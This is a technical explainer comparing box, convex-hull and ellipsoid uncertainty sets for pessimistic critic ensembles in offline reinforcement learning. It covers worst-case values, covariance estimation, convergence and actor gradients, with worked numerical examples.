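The minimum is still the most common way to combine critics in offline learning, according to *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025). SAC-N is also still used, for example in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026). But Jackson and colleagues found no method that did well on every dataset, and the two most competitive, ReBRAC and IQL, use only two critics and rely on imitating recorded actions. SAC-N's results can also be fragile. Jackson and colleagues' reimplementation scored 3.2 on the walker2d expert data, whereas An and colleagues had reported 107.4 with 100 networks.

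### Building the convex hull

The convex hull set contains every weighted average of the sampled Q-vectors:

U_hull = { λ₁q₁ + … + λ_N q_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0 and the λᵢ sum to one }.

The convex hull of (10, 4) and (6, 9) is the line segment between them. The box's corner (6, 4) is not on it, because lowering the first entry along the segment raises the second.

A policy's value under a mixture of samples is the same mixture of its values under the individual samples:

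π·(λ₁q₁ + … + λ_N q_N) = λ₁(π·q₁) + … + λ_N(π·q_N).

A weighted average of N numbers cannot be lower than the lowest of them, so the worst case is at least minᵢ π·qᵢ. Chenreddy and Delage derive this inequality. The worst case equals this bound because each sample is itself in the hull, with weight one on itself and zero on the others. The worst-case Q-vector is therefore the sampled vector with the lowest policy-weighted average. If several samples tie for the lowest, any mixture of them is also a worst case.

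The learner doesn't need to construct the hull, because the list of samples is enough. *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* (2017) notes the same equivalence for route planning, where each sample is a list of travel costs. Finding the best route is an ordinary shortest-path problem with a box of costs, but with a hull it is NP-hard even for two samples, meaning that no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently. The hull problem is hard because a traveller must choose one whole route. A policy can divide its probability among actions, so finding the best policy remains a linear program.

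With all values taken at the next state, the two training targets are

box: y = r + γ [ Σ π(a) minᵢ qᵢ(a) + αH(π) ]

hull: y = r + γ [ minᵢ Σ π(a) qᵢ(a) + αH(π) ].

The box takes the minimum over samples for each action and then averages over actions, whereas the hull averages over actions for each sample and then takes the minimum over samples. As a result, an actor trained with the box learns from each action's lowest value, which may come from a different network for each action, while an actor trained with the hull learns from a single network's Q-vector in each state.

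### Why the hull is never more pessimistic

Every point in the hull is also in the box. A point in the hull is a mixture q = λ₁q₁ + … + λ_N q_N. For each action a, the entry q(a) is a weighted average of the sampled values q₁(a), …, q_N(a), so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. Since this is true for every action, q satisfies all the limits that define the box.

The box contains the hull, so the worst-case value over the hull is at least as high as over the box, for every policy and every collection of samples. The two values are equal exactly when one sample has the lowest value for every action the policy might take. This is always true if the policy takes a single action with certainty.

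The normal approximation shows how large the difference can be. If the sampled Q-vectors are independent draws from a joint normal distribution, the policy-weighted averages π·qᵢ are independent normal draws too, so the formula for the expected minimum applies to them. The hull's expected penalty is then c_N times the standard deviation of π·q, and the box's is c_N times the policy-weighted average of the actions' separate standard deviations.

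With two equally likely actions, each with standard deviation σ, and 100 samples, the box's penalty is 2.51σ however the errors are related. The hull's penalty is 2.51σ if the two errors always move together, 1.77σ if they are independent, and zero if they cancel exactly. With four equally likely actions and independent errors, the hull's penalty is about 1.25σ. The hull's penalty therefore reflects diversification across actions, much as the risk of an investment portfolio depends on whether its assets fall together.

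### Two examples with identical intervals

Two small sets of samples show the difference without any assumption about the distribution. A policy chooses actions A and B with equal probability. In both sets, the sampled values of each action are 2, 4, 6 and 8, but the values of A and B are paired differently.

| | Opposed errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled Q-vectors (A, B) | (8, 2), (2, 8), (6, 6), (4, 4) | (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4), (4, 6) |
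| Policy's value under each sample | 5, 5, 6, 4 | 8, 2, 5, 5 |
| Worst-case Q-vector, box | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Worst-case value, box | 2 | 2 |
| Worst-case Q-vector, hull | (4, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Worst-case value, hull | 4 | 2 |

With opposed errors, action A has its lowest value in the sample where B has its highest, and vice versa. The coin-flip policy's value is at least 4 in every sample. The box's worst case is (2, 2), which lies outside the hull because the two entries of every point in the hull add up to at least 8. With shared errors, (2, 2) is one of the samples, so the hull and the box have the same worst case. These results are for the coin-flip policy, and other policies can have different worst cases over the same hull.

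With a reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and no entropy term, the targets for opposed errors are

box: 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

hull: 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

Averaging the samples would give a target of 5.5. With shared errors, both sets give 2.8. The 1.8 difference between the box and hull targets is for a single step, and it compounds over repeated updates.

The higher target is an improvement only if the pairing of values in the samples reflects a real relationship between the action values. If the critics' errors are opposed by chance, perhaps because of their random initial weights, both actions could be worth 2, a possibility the box correctly includes.

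Increasing the number of samples, N, can enlarge a box or a hull but never shrink it, so a learner that draws more samples to describe the distribution better also becomes more cautious. The shortest-path study adjusts caution separately from N by scaling each sample's distance from the mean q̄ by a factor λ before forming the hull, which replaces qᵢ with q̄ + λ(qᵢ − q̄). At λ = 0.5, the hull's worst-case value for opposed errors rises from 4 to 4.5, halfway to the average of 5, and at λ = 2 it falls to 3. The same rescaling would work for a box, but Chenreddy and Delage use both sets without it, so N remains the only direct control over their size.

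## The ellipsoid

An ellipsoid relies on averages of the samples instead of their extremes. The sample mean is its centre, and the sample covariance determines its relative width in each direction. A separate radius sets its overall size, so a designer can make the learner more or less cautious without changing N.

### Building the set from samples

As before, q₁, …, q_N are the sampled Q-vectors in one state. Chenreddy and Delage first compute their mean and covariance:

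μ = average over i of qᵢ

Σ = average over i of (qᵢ − μ)(qᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

From here on, Σ is a matrix, not a summation sign, with one row and one column for each action. Its diagonal holds the variance of each action's value. The other entries are covariances, which are positive when two actions' errors tend to have the same sign and negative when they tend to have opposite signs. Both averages divide by N, whereas many statistics packages divide the covariance by N − 1.

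The next step is to measure how far each sample lies from the mean:

dᵢ² = (qᵢ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (qᵢ − μ).

dᵢ is the Mahalanobis distance between the sample and the mean. With a single action, it is the number of standard deviations between them. With several actions, it measures the sample's deviation from the mean relative to the spread of the samples in that direction.

The radius Υ is the smallest number for which the required share of the samples, the coverage level, has dᵢ ≤ Υ. At a coverage level of 100%, it is the largest of the N distances. The set is then

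U_ell = { q : (q − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (q − μ) ≤ Υ² }.

This method is common in robust optimisation. *Learning-based Robust Optimization* (2017) also uses the mean and covariance of the data to set an ellipsoid's shape, then calibrates its size on data.

For the four samples with opposed errors, (8, 2), (2, 8), (6, 6) and (4, 4), the mean is (5, 5), both variances are 5 and the covariance is −4. The inverse of Σ is one ninth of the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The sample (8, 2) deviates from the mean by (3, −3), so its squared distance is (45 − 72 + 45)/9 = 2. The sample (6, 6) deviates by (1, 1), but its squared distance, (5 + 8 + 5)/9, is also 2 because the samples vary much less in that direction. The other two samples have the same deviations with opposite signs, so all four lie on the boundary and Υ = √2 at any coverage level. The ellipse is three times as long in the direction (1, −1),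 where one action gains what the other loses, as in the direction (1, 1), where both rise together.

### The worst-case value

Every point in the set has the form q = μ + Σ^½ ζ, where Σ^½ is the symmetric square root of Σ and ζ is a vector of length at most Υ. The policy's value at that point is

π·q = π·μ + (Σ^½ π)·ζ.

Only the last term depends on ζ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never lower than minus the product of their lengths, so this term is at least −Υ times the length of Σ^½ π. That length is √(πᵀΣπ). The term reaches this bound when ζ has length Υ and points in exactly the opposite direction to Σ^½ π. Substituting that ζ gives

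worst-case value: π·μ − Υ √(πᵀΣπ)

worst-case Q-vector: μ − Υ Σπ / √(πᵀΣπ).

The square root is the standard deviation of the policy's value across the samples. Under sample i the policy is worth π·qᵢ, which differs from its average value by π·(qᵢ − μ). The average of the squared differences is

average over i of πᵀ(qᵢ − μ)(qᵢ − μ)ᵀπ = πᵀΣπ.

The worst case over an ellipsoid is therefore the policy's average value minus Υ standard deviations of that value. Given Υ, the learner can compute the worst-case value from the N numbers π·qᵢ, without forming a matrix.

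With opposed errors, the coin-flip policy is worth 5, 5, 6 and 4 under the four samples. The variance of these values is 0.5, so the penalty is √2 × √0.5 = 1 and the worst case is 4. With the shared errors from the earlier example, the covariance is +4 instead of −4, and everything else in the construction stays the same.

| | Opposed errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of A and B | −4 | +4 |
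| Radius Υ | √2 | √2 |
| Standard deviation of the coin-flip policy's value | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Worst-case value, coin flip | 4 | 2 |
| Worst-case Q-vector, coin flip | (4, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Worst-case value, always A | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Worst-case Q-vector, always A | (1.84, 7.53) | (1.84, 2.47) |

For the coin flip, the ellipsoid gives the same worst cases as the hull. For a policy that always takes A, the worst case is 5 − √10 = 1.84, which is lower than any sampled value of A. The ellipse curves outwards between the samples, so the set contains values the sampler never produced.

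A full-coverage ellipsoid contains every sample and every weighted average of samples, so its worst-case value is never higher than the hull's. It can be higher or lower than the box's. With opposed errors, the box's worst case is 2 for both policies, while the ellipsoid's is higher for the coin flip and lower for always taking A. A lower coverage level shrinks the ellipsoid, which may then leave out part of the hull.

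### The epinet's ellipsoid

If both heads of an epinet are linear in the noise z, the learner can construct the ellipsoid without drawing any samples. Each action then has a vector b(a), which is the sum of a learned part and a fixed part from the prior head. Both parts depend on the state. A sampled action value is

q(s, a, z) = μ(s, a) + b(a)·z.

The entries of z are independent standard normals, so the Q-vector is jointly normal with mean μ(s). The covariance between the values of actions a and a′ is b(a)·b(a′). For instance, b(A) = (2, 1) and b(B) = (−1, −2) give each value a variance of 5, with a covariance of −4 between them. This is the same covariance matrix as for the four samples with opposed errors.

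The radius Υ also comes from a formula. The squared distance of a normally distributed vector from its mean follows a chi-square distribution with |A| degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of |A| squared standard normal numbers. Chenreddy and Delage set Υ² to the quantile of this distribution at the chosen coverage level. At 90% coverage, Υ is 2.15 for two actions, 2.79 for four and 5.10 for eighteen.

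With the two vectors above and a mean of (5, 5), the coin-flip policy's worst case at 90% coverage is 5 − 2.15 × 0.71 = 3.48. For the four samples, which had the same covariance, it was 4 at 100% coverage. The worst case is lower here because a normal distribution extends beyond any four points, and the region containing 90% of it is larger than the region containing all four samples.

The Gaussian assumption removes the sampling error from the mean, the covariance and the radius. Calling the same epinet twice in the same state therefore gives the same set, whereas a set built from random draws changes with each batch. The radius is the same in every state, so the penalty varies only with the standard deviation of the policy's value. No step sorts or counts samples, so the worst case changes smoothly with the network's weights as long as that standard deviation is above zero.

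In return, the sampler can only produce symmetric distributions with a single peak. It cannot represent two separate clusters of plausible Q-vectors, or an action that is probably mediocre but might be very good. A coverage level of 100% is also impossible, because a normal distribution has no outer limit. The original epinet of Osband and colleagues can produce samples that are not normally distributed, because its learned head feeds z into a small neural network together with the state's features and then multiplies the output by z.

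Chenreddy and Delage use linear heads mainly for speed and consider them generally sufficient in many reinforcement-learning settings. For strongly non-Gaussian cases, they suggest richer heads or a return to sampling. Sampling alone restores only part of what linear heads exclude, because a nonlinear head can produce skewed samples, but an ellipsoid built from them is still symmetric around their mean.

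### When the covariance has no inverse

The deviations qᵢ − μ sum to zero, so N samples can vary in at most N − 1 independent directions. If N is no larger than |A|, the samples have no spread in at least one direction. Σ is then singular, so it has no inverse and the distances dᵢ are undefined. In an Atari game with 18 actions, for example, an ensemble of ten critics would leave at least nine directions without spread.

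An epinet has the same problem if z has fewer entries than there are actions, because the covariance cannot have more independent directions than the noise. *Hypermodels for Exploration* (2020) notes that a linear generator needs as many noise inputs as there are network weights to represent a general Gaussian distribution over those weights, so the generator's parameter count grows with the square of the number of weights. For the Q-vector of a single state, |A| noise inputs are enough.

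The formula for the worst-case value uses Σ but not its inverse, so it remains valid for a flat ellipsoid. For example, the two Q-vectors (10, 4) and (6, 9) have mean (8, 6.5) and a singular covariance matrix with rows (4, −5) and (−5, 6.25). With Υ = 1, the ellipsoid is the line segment between the two samples, which is also their convex hull. The coin-flip policy has an average value of 7.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its worst case is 7, as before.

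The formula for the worst-case Q-vector is undefined when the policy's value has zero standard deviation, because it divides zero by zero. For such a policy, any member of the set is a worst case. One example is the mixture that takes the first action with probability 5/9, which is worth 7.33 under both samples. An actor that maximises the worst-case value without an entropy bonus moves towards this mixture, so an implementation has to handle the case explicitly, for example by using the mean Q-vector.

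If a linear epinet's noise vector z has fewer entries than there are actions, the worst-case formula still holds, and the chi-square quantile still gives a radius because it needs no inverse. However, that radius is too large if the degrees of freedom are set to the number of actions. With 8 entries in z and 18 actions, the squared distance within the flat ellipsoid follows a chi-square distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, so the correct 90% radius is 3.66. The 90% radius for 18 degrees of freedom, 5.10, would contain about 99.9% of the distribution.

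A sample-based radius can be computed by using a generalised inverse to measure distances only in the directions where the samples vary. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove that if N samples have at least N − 1 variables and are in general position, which rules out duplicates and similar coincidences, every sample is equally far from the mean and the distance depends only on N. They divide the covariance by N − 1. Dividing by N instead makes the squared distance exactly N − 1. Ten critics in an 18-action game would then always give Υ = 3, at any coverage level and whatever the critics had learned.

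The same limits affect ensembles that are only slightly larger. If Σ has an inverse, the squared distances average |A|, the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ. None can exceed N − 1, a bound that Pires and Branco note holds for any dataset. At N = |A| + 1 the average equals this bound, so all the squared distances are equal. The radius for 90% coverage is then the same as for 100%, so lowering the coverage level cannot exclude an outlying critic. With 20 critics and 18 actions, the squared distances average 18 and cannot exceed 19, so the full-coverage radius is at most 3% larger than the square root of that average. With 100 critics and two actions, the average is 2 and the bound is 99, so an outlier's distance can be much larger than the others.

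### Ridge, shrinkage and fixed radii

*Covariance matrix estimation in the singular case using regularized Cholesky factor* (2025) considers regularisation mandatory when there are fewer samples than dimensions, and advisable when there are only slightly more. The simplest form is a ridge, which replaces Σ with Σ + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Every direction then has some spread, and the inverse exists. The standard deviation in the worst-case value becomes

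√(πᵀΣπ + ε‖π‖²),

where ‖π‖² is the sum of the squared action probabilities. This sum is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 1/|A| for one that chooses uniformly. A ridge therefore penalises near-deterministic policies a little more and encourages mixing, in addition to the entropy bonus. It also prevents the division by zero. But ε has the units of a squared action value, so a value that suits a task with returns around 1 has almost no effect if returns are around 1,000.

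Shrinkage avoids this by moving Σ partway towards a multiple of the identity matrix that has the same average variance. *Covariance Estimation* (2012) describes the best-known version, by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf. It weights the identity matrix and the sample covariance to minimise the expected squared error of the estimate for large samples. Shrinkage keeps the ellipsoid's axes pointing in the same directions but makes their lengths more equal.

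This makes the worst case too low if the correlations are real. With opposed errors and a weight of 0.2 on the identity part, the variances stay at 5 and the covariance changes from −4 to −3.2. The standard deviation of the coin-flip policy's value rises from 0.71 to 0.95, the full-coverage radius rises from 1.41 to 1.48, and the worst case falls from 4 to 3.59. With very few critics, the estimated correlation may be mostly noise, and the lower figure may be better. A weight of 1 would discard the correlations.

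A third remedy is to choose Υ in advance, as the epinet version does, which removes the need for the distances. The penalty is then a constant multiple of the standard deviation of the policy's value, like the one used by the actor in MSG. A fixed radius works for any N of at least two and any number of actions, but the share of samples inside the set varies from state to state. Only a radius of at least √(N − 1) guarantees that the set contains them all. Since the squared distances average |A|, a radius that suits a task with two actions will exclude most of the samples in a task with many actions if N is large.

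### A better sample can lower the bound

An ellipsoid extends equally far above and below its mean, so an unusually high sample can push its lower end down. Suppose there is only one action, with sampled values 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the farthest samples are 3 away, so the full-coverage interval runs from 2 to 8. If the highest sample rises to 20, the mean becomes 8 and the farthest sample is 12 away, so the interval runs from −4 to 20. The worst-case value drops from 2 to −4 even though no sample fell, while for the box and the hull it stays at 2.

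The problem can also change which action looks better. Suppose A has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 and B has the values 2, 4, 6 and 20, in the same sample order, so B is at least as good as A under every sample. The full-coverage ellipsoid for the two actions has a radius of √3. The worst case is 1.13 for always taking A and −4.25 for always taking B. An actor trained on these numbers would avoid B because one critic rated it highly. With a box or a hull, both policies have a worst case of 2.

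A coverage level below 100% helps if there are few enough outliers. For example, ten samples of a single action might have the values 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 8 and 20. At 90% coverage, the interval has to include only the nine samples nearest to the mean of 6.5, so it leaves out the 20 and its lower end is 2. If the samples are instead 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8, 8, 20 and 20, the interval must include one of the samples at 20, and its lower end is −4 again.

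A fixed radius doesn't solve the problem either. If sample i gives the policy a value zᵢ standard deviations above the average, raising that value by a small amount changes the worst case by

(1 − Υzᵢ)/N

times that amount. The first term comes from the higher mean and the second from the larger standard deviation. The worst case falls whenever zᵢ is greater than 1/Υ. At Υ = 2.15, the 90% radius for two actions, the threshold is 0.47 standard deviations, and about a third of normally distributed samples lie above it. A positive outlier is therefore not necessary for the effect, only the most visible case of it.

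In financial mathematics, risk measures that combine an average with a measure of spread can have the same defect. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) notes that such measures, including those based on the standard deviation, are not monotone in general, and looks for conditions that make them monotone.

### The missing step in the convergence proof

Convergence proofs for pessimistic value updates usually show that the update is a contraction. If two sets of estimates differ by at most D anywhere, then after the update they differ by at most γD. Repeated updates then converge to a single solution from any starting point. For a fixed policy, it is enough to check two conditions that David Blackwell identified, which *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states together with a short proof:

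- Raising some of the estimates never lowers any updated value.
- Adding a constant c to all the estimates raises the updated values by at most γc.

Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most D. Then Q₁ is nowhere higher than Q₂ + D. By the first condition, the update of Q₁ is nowhere higher than the update of (Q₂ + D). By the second condition, the update of (Q₂ + D) is at most γD higher than the update of Q₂. Swapping Q₁ and Q₂ gives the same limit in the other direction.

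Ellipsoids meet the second condition, because adding c to every sample raises the mean by c and leaves the covariance and the radius unchanged. They violate the first, as the rise from 8 to 20 shows. The contraction can also fail. If the samples 2, 4, 6 and 8 become 1, 3, 5 and 9, each changes by 1. The mean falls from 5 to 4.5, the distance to the farthest sample grows from 3 to 4.5, and the lower end of the full-coverage interval falls from 2 to 0. With γ = 0.9, the training target changes by 1.8, more than any of the estimates did. With many samples, a similar change can move the lower end by almost 3.

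A minimum does not have this problem, because if no sample moves by more than 1, neither the lowest value of an action nor the lowest policy-weighted average can move by more than 1. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) also proves this for the k-th lowest of N estimates, and uses it to show that a pessimistic update based on an ensemble of environment models is a contraction. Taking the second- or third-lowest policy value would therefore ignore the one or two most pessimistic critics and still be monotone. However, this value is not in general the worst case over any set of Q-vectors, and it is harder to maximise over policies.

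Some theoretical algorithms do subtract a standard deviation and still converge, because their designers build the penalty so that it preserves monotonicity. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the main part of the penalty for an action tried n times is

max{ √(c·Var/n), 2c/((1−γ)n) },

where Var is the variance of the estimated value across possible next states and c includes a logarithmic factor. The second term is a floor. Whenever the first term exceeds it, Var is so large that raising one next state's value increases the penalty by at most half as much as it increases the average. For γ of at least 1/2 the update is a contraction, and after t rounds the error is at most γᵗ/(1−γ).

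Designing for monotonicity came from work on agents that explore. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) adds a standard deviation to the estimate instead of subtracting it, and chooses the constants so that higher next-state values never lower the result. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar argument. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) averages ensemble estimates with weights proportional to exp(−qᵢ/λ), and proves that this average preserves order if λ is at least the largest gap between two estimates. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) extends the contraction proof to agents averse to randomness in the environment.

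A floor on the penalty would not help an ellipsoid of the usual size. In the theoretical penalty, the multiplier of the standard deviation shrinks as n grows, so a modest floor is enough, but an ellipsoid's radius does not shrink with more data. At Υ = 2, the penalty can rise faster than the average even when the samples are as far apart as their range permits. The floor would therefore have to exceed every possible penalty, and the learner would subtract the same constant everywhere. Making the radius small enough for monotonicity is no better, because it would have to be at most 1/√(N − 1), or about 0.1 with 100 critics.

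These examples show that the standard convergence proof does not apply to an ellipsoid, but they do not show that training with one diverges. If the covariance doesn't depend on the current action values, the penalty for a fixed policy is a constant in each state, and the update is again a contraction. An epinet that fits each state and action separately nearly meets this condition, because with a shared target its spread depends on the artificial noise and the number of trials. The infinitely wide ensembles that Ghasemipour and colleagues analyse have a similar property, because with shared targets their spread comes only from the initial weights. In finite networks that are still learning their features, the spread can change with the action values, so the standard argument does not guarantee that the updates converge.

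## How the worst case depends on the policy

Most of the calculations so far gave the worst-case value of one fixed policy. During training the actor keeps changing the policy, and the worst-case Q-vector may change with it. The shape of the uncertainty set affects how that vector changes, and therefore which policy the actor learns.

### A game in each state

Chenreddy and Delage describe the worst case as a game between the agent and an imaginary adversary. In each state, the agent picks the action probabilities π. The adversary knows π and picks the Q-vector q in the set that minimizes π·q.

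With a box, the adversary's best reply to every policy is the same corner, where each action has its lowest value. The adversary could get the same result by waiting until the agent has drawn an action and then picking the worst sample for that action. With a hull, the adversary has to choose a sample before the draw. Randomising can therefore protect the agent with a hull but not with a box, just as it doesn't help in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who moves last.

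The table shows the adversary's replies for the four samples with opposed errors, (8, 2), (2, 8), (6, 6) and (4, 4). Each cell gives the worst-case value, followed by the worst-case Q-vector.

| Probabilities of A and B | Box | Hull | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 at (2, 2) | 2 at (2, 8) | 1.84 at (1.84, 7.53) |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 2 at (2, 2) | 3.5 at (2, 8) | 3.20 at (1.95, 6.94) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 at (2, 2) | 4 at (4, 4) | 4 at (4, 4) |

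Let p be the probability of A. The hull's worst-case value is 2 + 6p for p up to 1/3, then 4 until p = 2/3, and 8 − 6p beyond that. At p = 2/3, the adversary's reply jumps from (4, 4) to (2, 8). The ellipsoid's worst-case value is the smooth curve 5 − √(1 + 36(p − 0.5)²), and the reply moves continuously along the boundary of the set. It can still move fast, going from (4, 4) to (3.18, 4.90) as p rises from 0.5 to 0.55, while the hull's reply stays at (4, 4).

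The box and the hull give the same worst-case value for any policy that always takes the same action, but the Q-vectors that attain this value can be very different. If the agent always takes A, the algorithm uses (2, 2) with the box and (2, 8) with the hull. A's value is 2 in both vectors, but B's value is equal to A's with the box and far higher with the hull.

Chenreddy and Delage plotted the worst-case action-value vector in each set for three states of their machine-replacement problem while varying the policy. This vector stayed fixed for the box but moved for the convex hull and the ellipsoid. The plots come from the first epoch of training, so the shapes of these sets probably depend more on the networks' random initial weights than on the data.

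### How each action's uncertainty counts

With normally distributed errors and a policy fixed in advance, the box's penalty is proportional to the policy-weighted average of the actions' standard deviations σ(a), and the penalties for the hull and the ellipsoid to the standard deviation of the policy's value. Written out with the correlation ρ(a, b) between the values of two actions, the variance of the policy's value is

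πᵀΣπ = sum over a and b of π(a)π(b)σ(a)σ(b)ρ(a, b).

No correlation exceeds 1, so the standard deviation of the policy's value is at most the policy-weighted average of the standard deviations of the individual action values. The two are equal if the values of all the actions the policy uses are perfectly positively correlated, or if the policy uses only one action.

The same quantity can be split up by action. Let ρ(a, π) be the correlation between the value of action a and the value of the whole policy. The ellipsoid's worst-case value for action a is then

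μ(a) − Υσ(a)ρ(a, π).

An action whose error is uncorrelated with the policy's current error therefore incurs no penalty at first, however uncertain its value is. If the two errors are negatively correlated, the action gets a bonus.

Suppose A has a mean of 5 and B a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Their errors are independent, and Υ = 2. For an agent that always takes A, the worst-case vector is (3, 4), so B has the higher worst-case value despite its lower mean. As the agent shifts probability to B, B's correlation with the policy rises and its advantage shrinks. The best mixture takes A 69% of the time and has a worst-case value of 3.18, compared with 3 for always taking A. If the errors were perfectly correlated instead, the worst-case vector would be (3, 2), and the agent would always take A.

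### A small advantage for one action

In the example with opposed errors, the box gives every policy a worst case of 2, so they all tie for an agent without an entropy bonus. Adding 0.5 to every sampled value of A breaks the tie. The samples become (8.5, 2), (2.5, 8), (6.5, 6) and (4.5, 4), and the covariance and radius stay the same. The table lists the policy with the highest worst-case value for each set.

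| | Box | Hull | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy (A, B) | (1, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | (0.51, 0.49) |
| Its worst-case value over the set | 2.5 | 4.33 | 4.25 |
| Its lowest value under any sample | 2.5 | 4.33 | 4.26 |
| Its average value | 5.5 | 5.33 | 5.26 |

With the box, the agent always takes A because A has the higher minimum. An agent that averaged the samples would do the same, so here the box lowers the value estimate without making the agent more cautious. With the hull, the agent's policy has an average value 0.17 lower than always taking A, but its lowest value under any sample is 1.83 higher.

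With the hull, the policy is (2/3, 1/3) for any advantage of A between 0 and 6. With the ellipsoid, the probability of choosing A rises gradually with its advantage, reaching 0.60 at an advantage of 3 and 1 at about 5.7.

The box's failure to encourage mixing depends on the agent's objective. Jiang and Xie point out that an agent can instead minimise its worst-case regret, meaning its shortfall from the best action. Randomising between two uncertain actions can then halve the regret. If both actions can have any value from 2 to 8, always taking A risks a regret of 6, since A may be worth 2 and B worth 8. Choosing between them by coin flip reduces the worst-case expected regret to 3. ERSAC uses the worst-case value rather than regret, so this benefit does not apply.

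### What the actor learns from

To improve the policy, the actor needs to know how the worst-case value V(π) changes when the policy changes. Let q* be a worst-case Q-vector for π. If the agent switches to another policy π′, the adversary can still choose q*, so

V(π′) ≤ π′·q* = V(π) + (π′ − π)·q*.

The function V therefore lies below a flat plane that touches it at π and whose slope is q*. This makes V concave, and it means that the actor can treat q* as a constant when it computes its gradient. Economists know this result as the envelope theorem. For a policy network with parameters φ, Chenreddy and Delage obtain the gradient

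sum over a of q*(a) ∇π(a) + α∇H(π),

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to φ. This is the ordinary soft actor-critic gradient with the worst-case Q-vector in place of the usual estimate.

If the network applies a softmax to one score per action, the first part of the gradient for action a's score is π(a)(q*(a) − π·q*). This part raises an action's score if the action's worst-case value is above the policy's. For the original opposed errors and the policy (0.75, 0.25), this part is 0 for A with the box, −1.13 with the hull and −0.94 with the ellipsoid. With the box, only the entropy bonus moves this policy towards a more even mixture.

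The hull's gradient becomes small when the policy is nearly deterministic. At p = 0.999 the gradient for A is only −0.006, even though B looks better by 6. If an actor's policy becomes nearly deterministic early in training, it may take a long time to shift toward a better mixed policy.

The hull's worst-case value also has kinks at policies where two samples tie for the lowest value. In the example with the small advantage, V rises with slope 0.5 until p = 2/3 and then falls with slope −5.5. The best policy is at this kink, where the gradient jumps instead of passing through zero, so an actor with a fixed step size will keep stepping back and forth across it. The ellipsoid's worst-case value can have a kink only where the policy's value has zero standard deviation.

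At the kink, any mixture of the two tied samples is a worst case. Putting weight 11/12 on (4.5, 4) and 1/12 on (2.5, 8) gives (4.33, 4.33). Both actions have the same value under this Q-vector, so the agent cannot gain by changing its policy against it. The Q-vector for which the best policy is optimal can therefore be one that no network in the ensemble produced.

### Entropy turns the best policy into a softmax

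With the entropy bonus, the agent maximises the minimum over q of π·q + αH(π). This expression is concave in π and linear in q. The box, convex hull and ellipsoid are all convex, closed and bounded, so Sion's minimax theorem implies that the maximum over π and the minimum over q can be swapped without changing the value.

If the adversary moves first and picks q, the agent's best reply is the softmax policy, with probabilities proportional to exp(q(a)/α), and its value is

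α log( sum over a of exp(q(a)/α) ).

The adversary therefore picks the q̂ in the set that minimises this expression. The robust policy is the softmax of q̂, and q̂ is a worst-case Q-vector for that policy.

In the example with the small advantage and α = 0.2, q̂ is (2.5, 2) with the box, and the agent takes A 92% of the time. With the hull, q̂ is (4.38, 4.24), and the agent takes A two-thirds of the time, as it did without the bonus, because the kink is too sharp for the bonus to move the policy off it. With the ellipsoid, the probability of A is still about 0.51.

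Despite this result, an actor that repeatedly jumps to the softmax of the current worst-case vector may never converge. Suppose the agent uses the hull and starts by taking A 75% of the time. The worst-case vector is (2.5, 8), and its softmax puts almost all probability on B. The worst case for that new policy is (8.5, 2), whose softmax puts almost all probability on A. The worst case is then (2.5, 8) again, so the policy switches between the two extremes forever.

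Theoretical algorithms avoid such cycles by changing the policy gradually. Jiang and Xie describe PSPI, which finds the worst-case value function for its current policy in each round, multiplies each action's probability by exp(η q*(a)) for a small step size η, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This update is a form of mirror descent. PSPI outputs a mixture of the policies from all rounds, drawing one at random at the start of each episode. Its optimisation error shrinks in proportion to √(log|A|/K) after K rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

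ERSAC takes small gradient steps too, but it keeps only the latest policy, so the guarantee for the mixture doesn't apply to it. Its policy network also shares parameters across states, so the best policy in one state may conflict with the best in another. According to Jiang and Xie, how to handle such restricted policies efficiently is an open problem.

### The same distinction in robust decision processes

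Researchers studying uncertain transition probabilities and rewards have long distinguished between these two kinds of adversary. The rectangular sets mentioned earlier, with a separate worst case for every state and action, are called (s,a)-rectangular. In an s-rectangular set, choices are separate between states but can be linked between actions in the same state. For fixed next-state values, each permitted choice in a state gives one Q-vector. These Q-vectors always form a box if the set is (s,a)-rectangular, but can form other shapes, including ellipsoids, if it is s-rectangular.

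For (s,a)-rectangular sets, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) attributes this result to 2005 work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. For s-rectangular sets, an optimal policy may have to be randomised, but *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it can still depend only on the current state. With no restriction on how the adversary's choices are linked, even evaluating one policy is NP-hard, and the best policy may have to depend on earlier states and actions.

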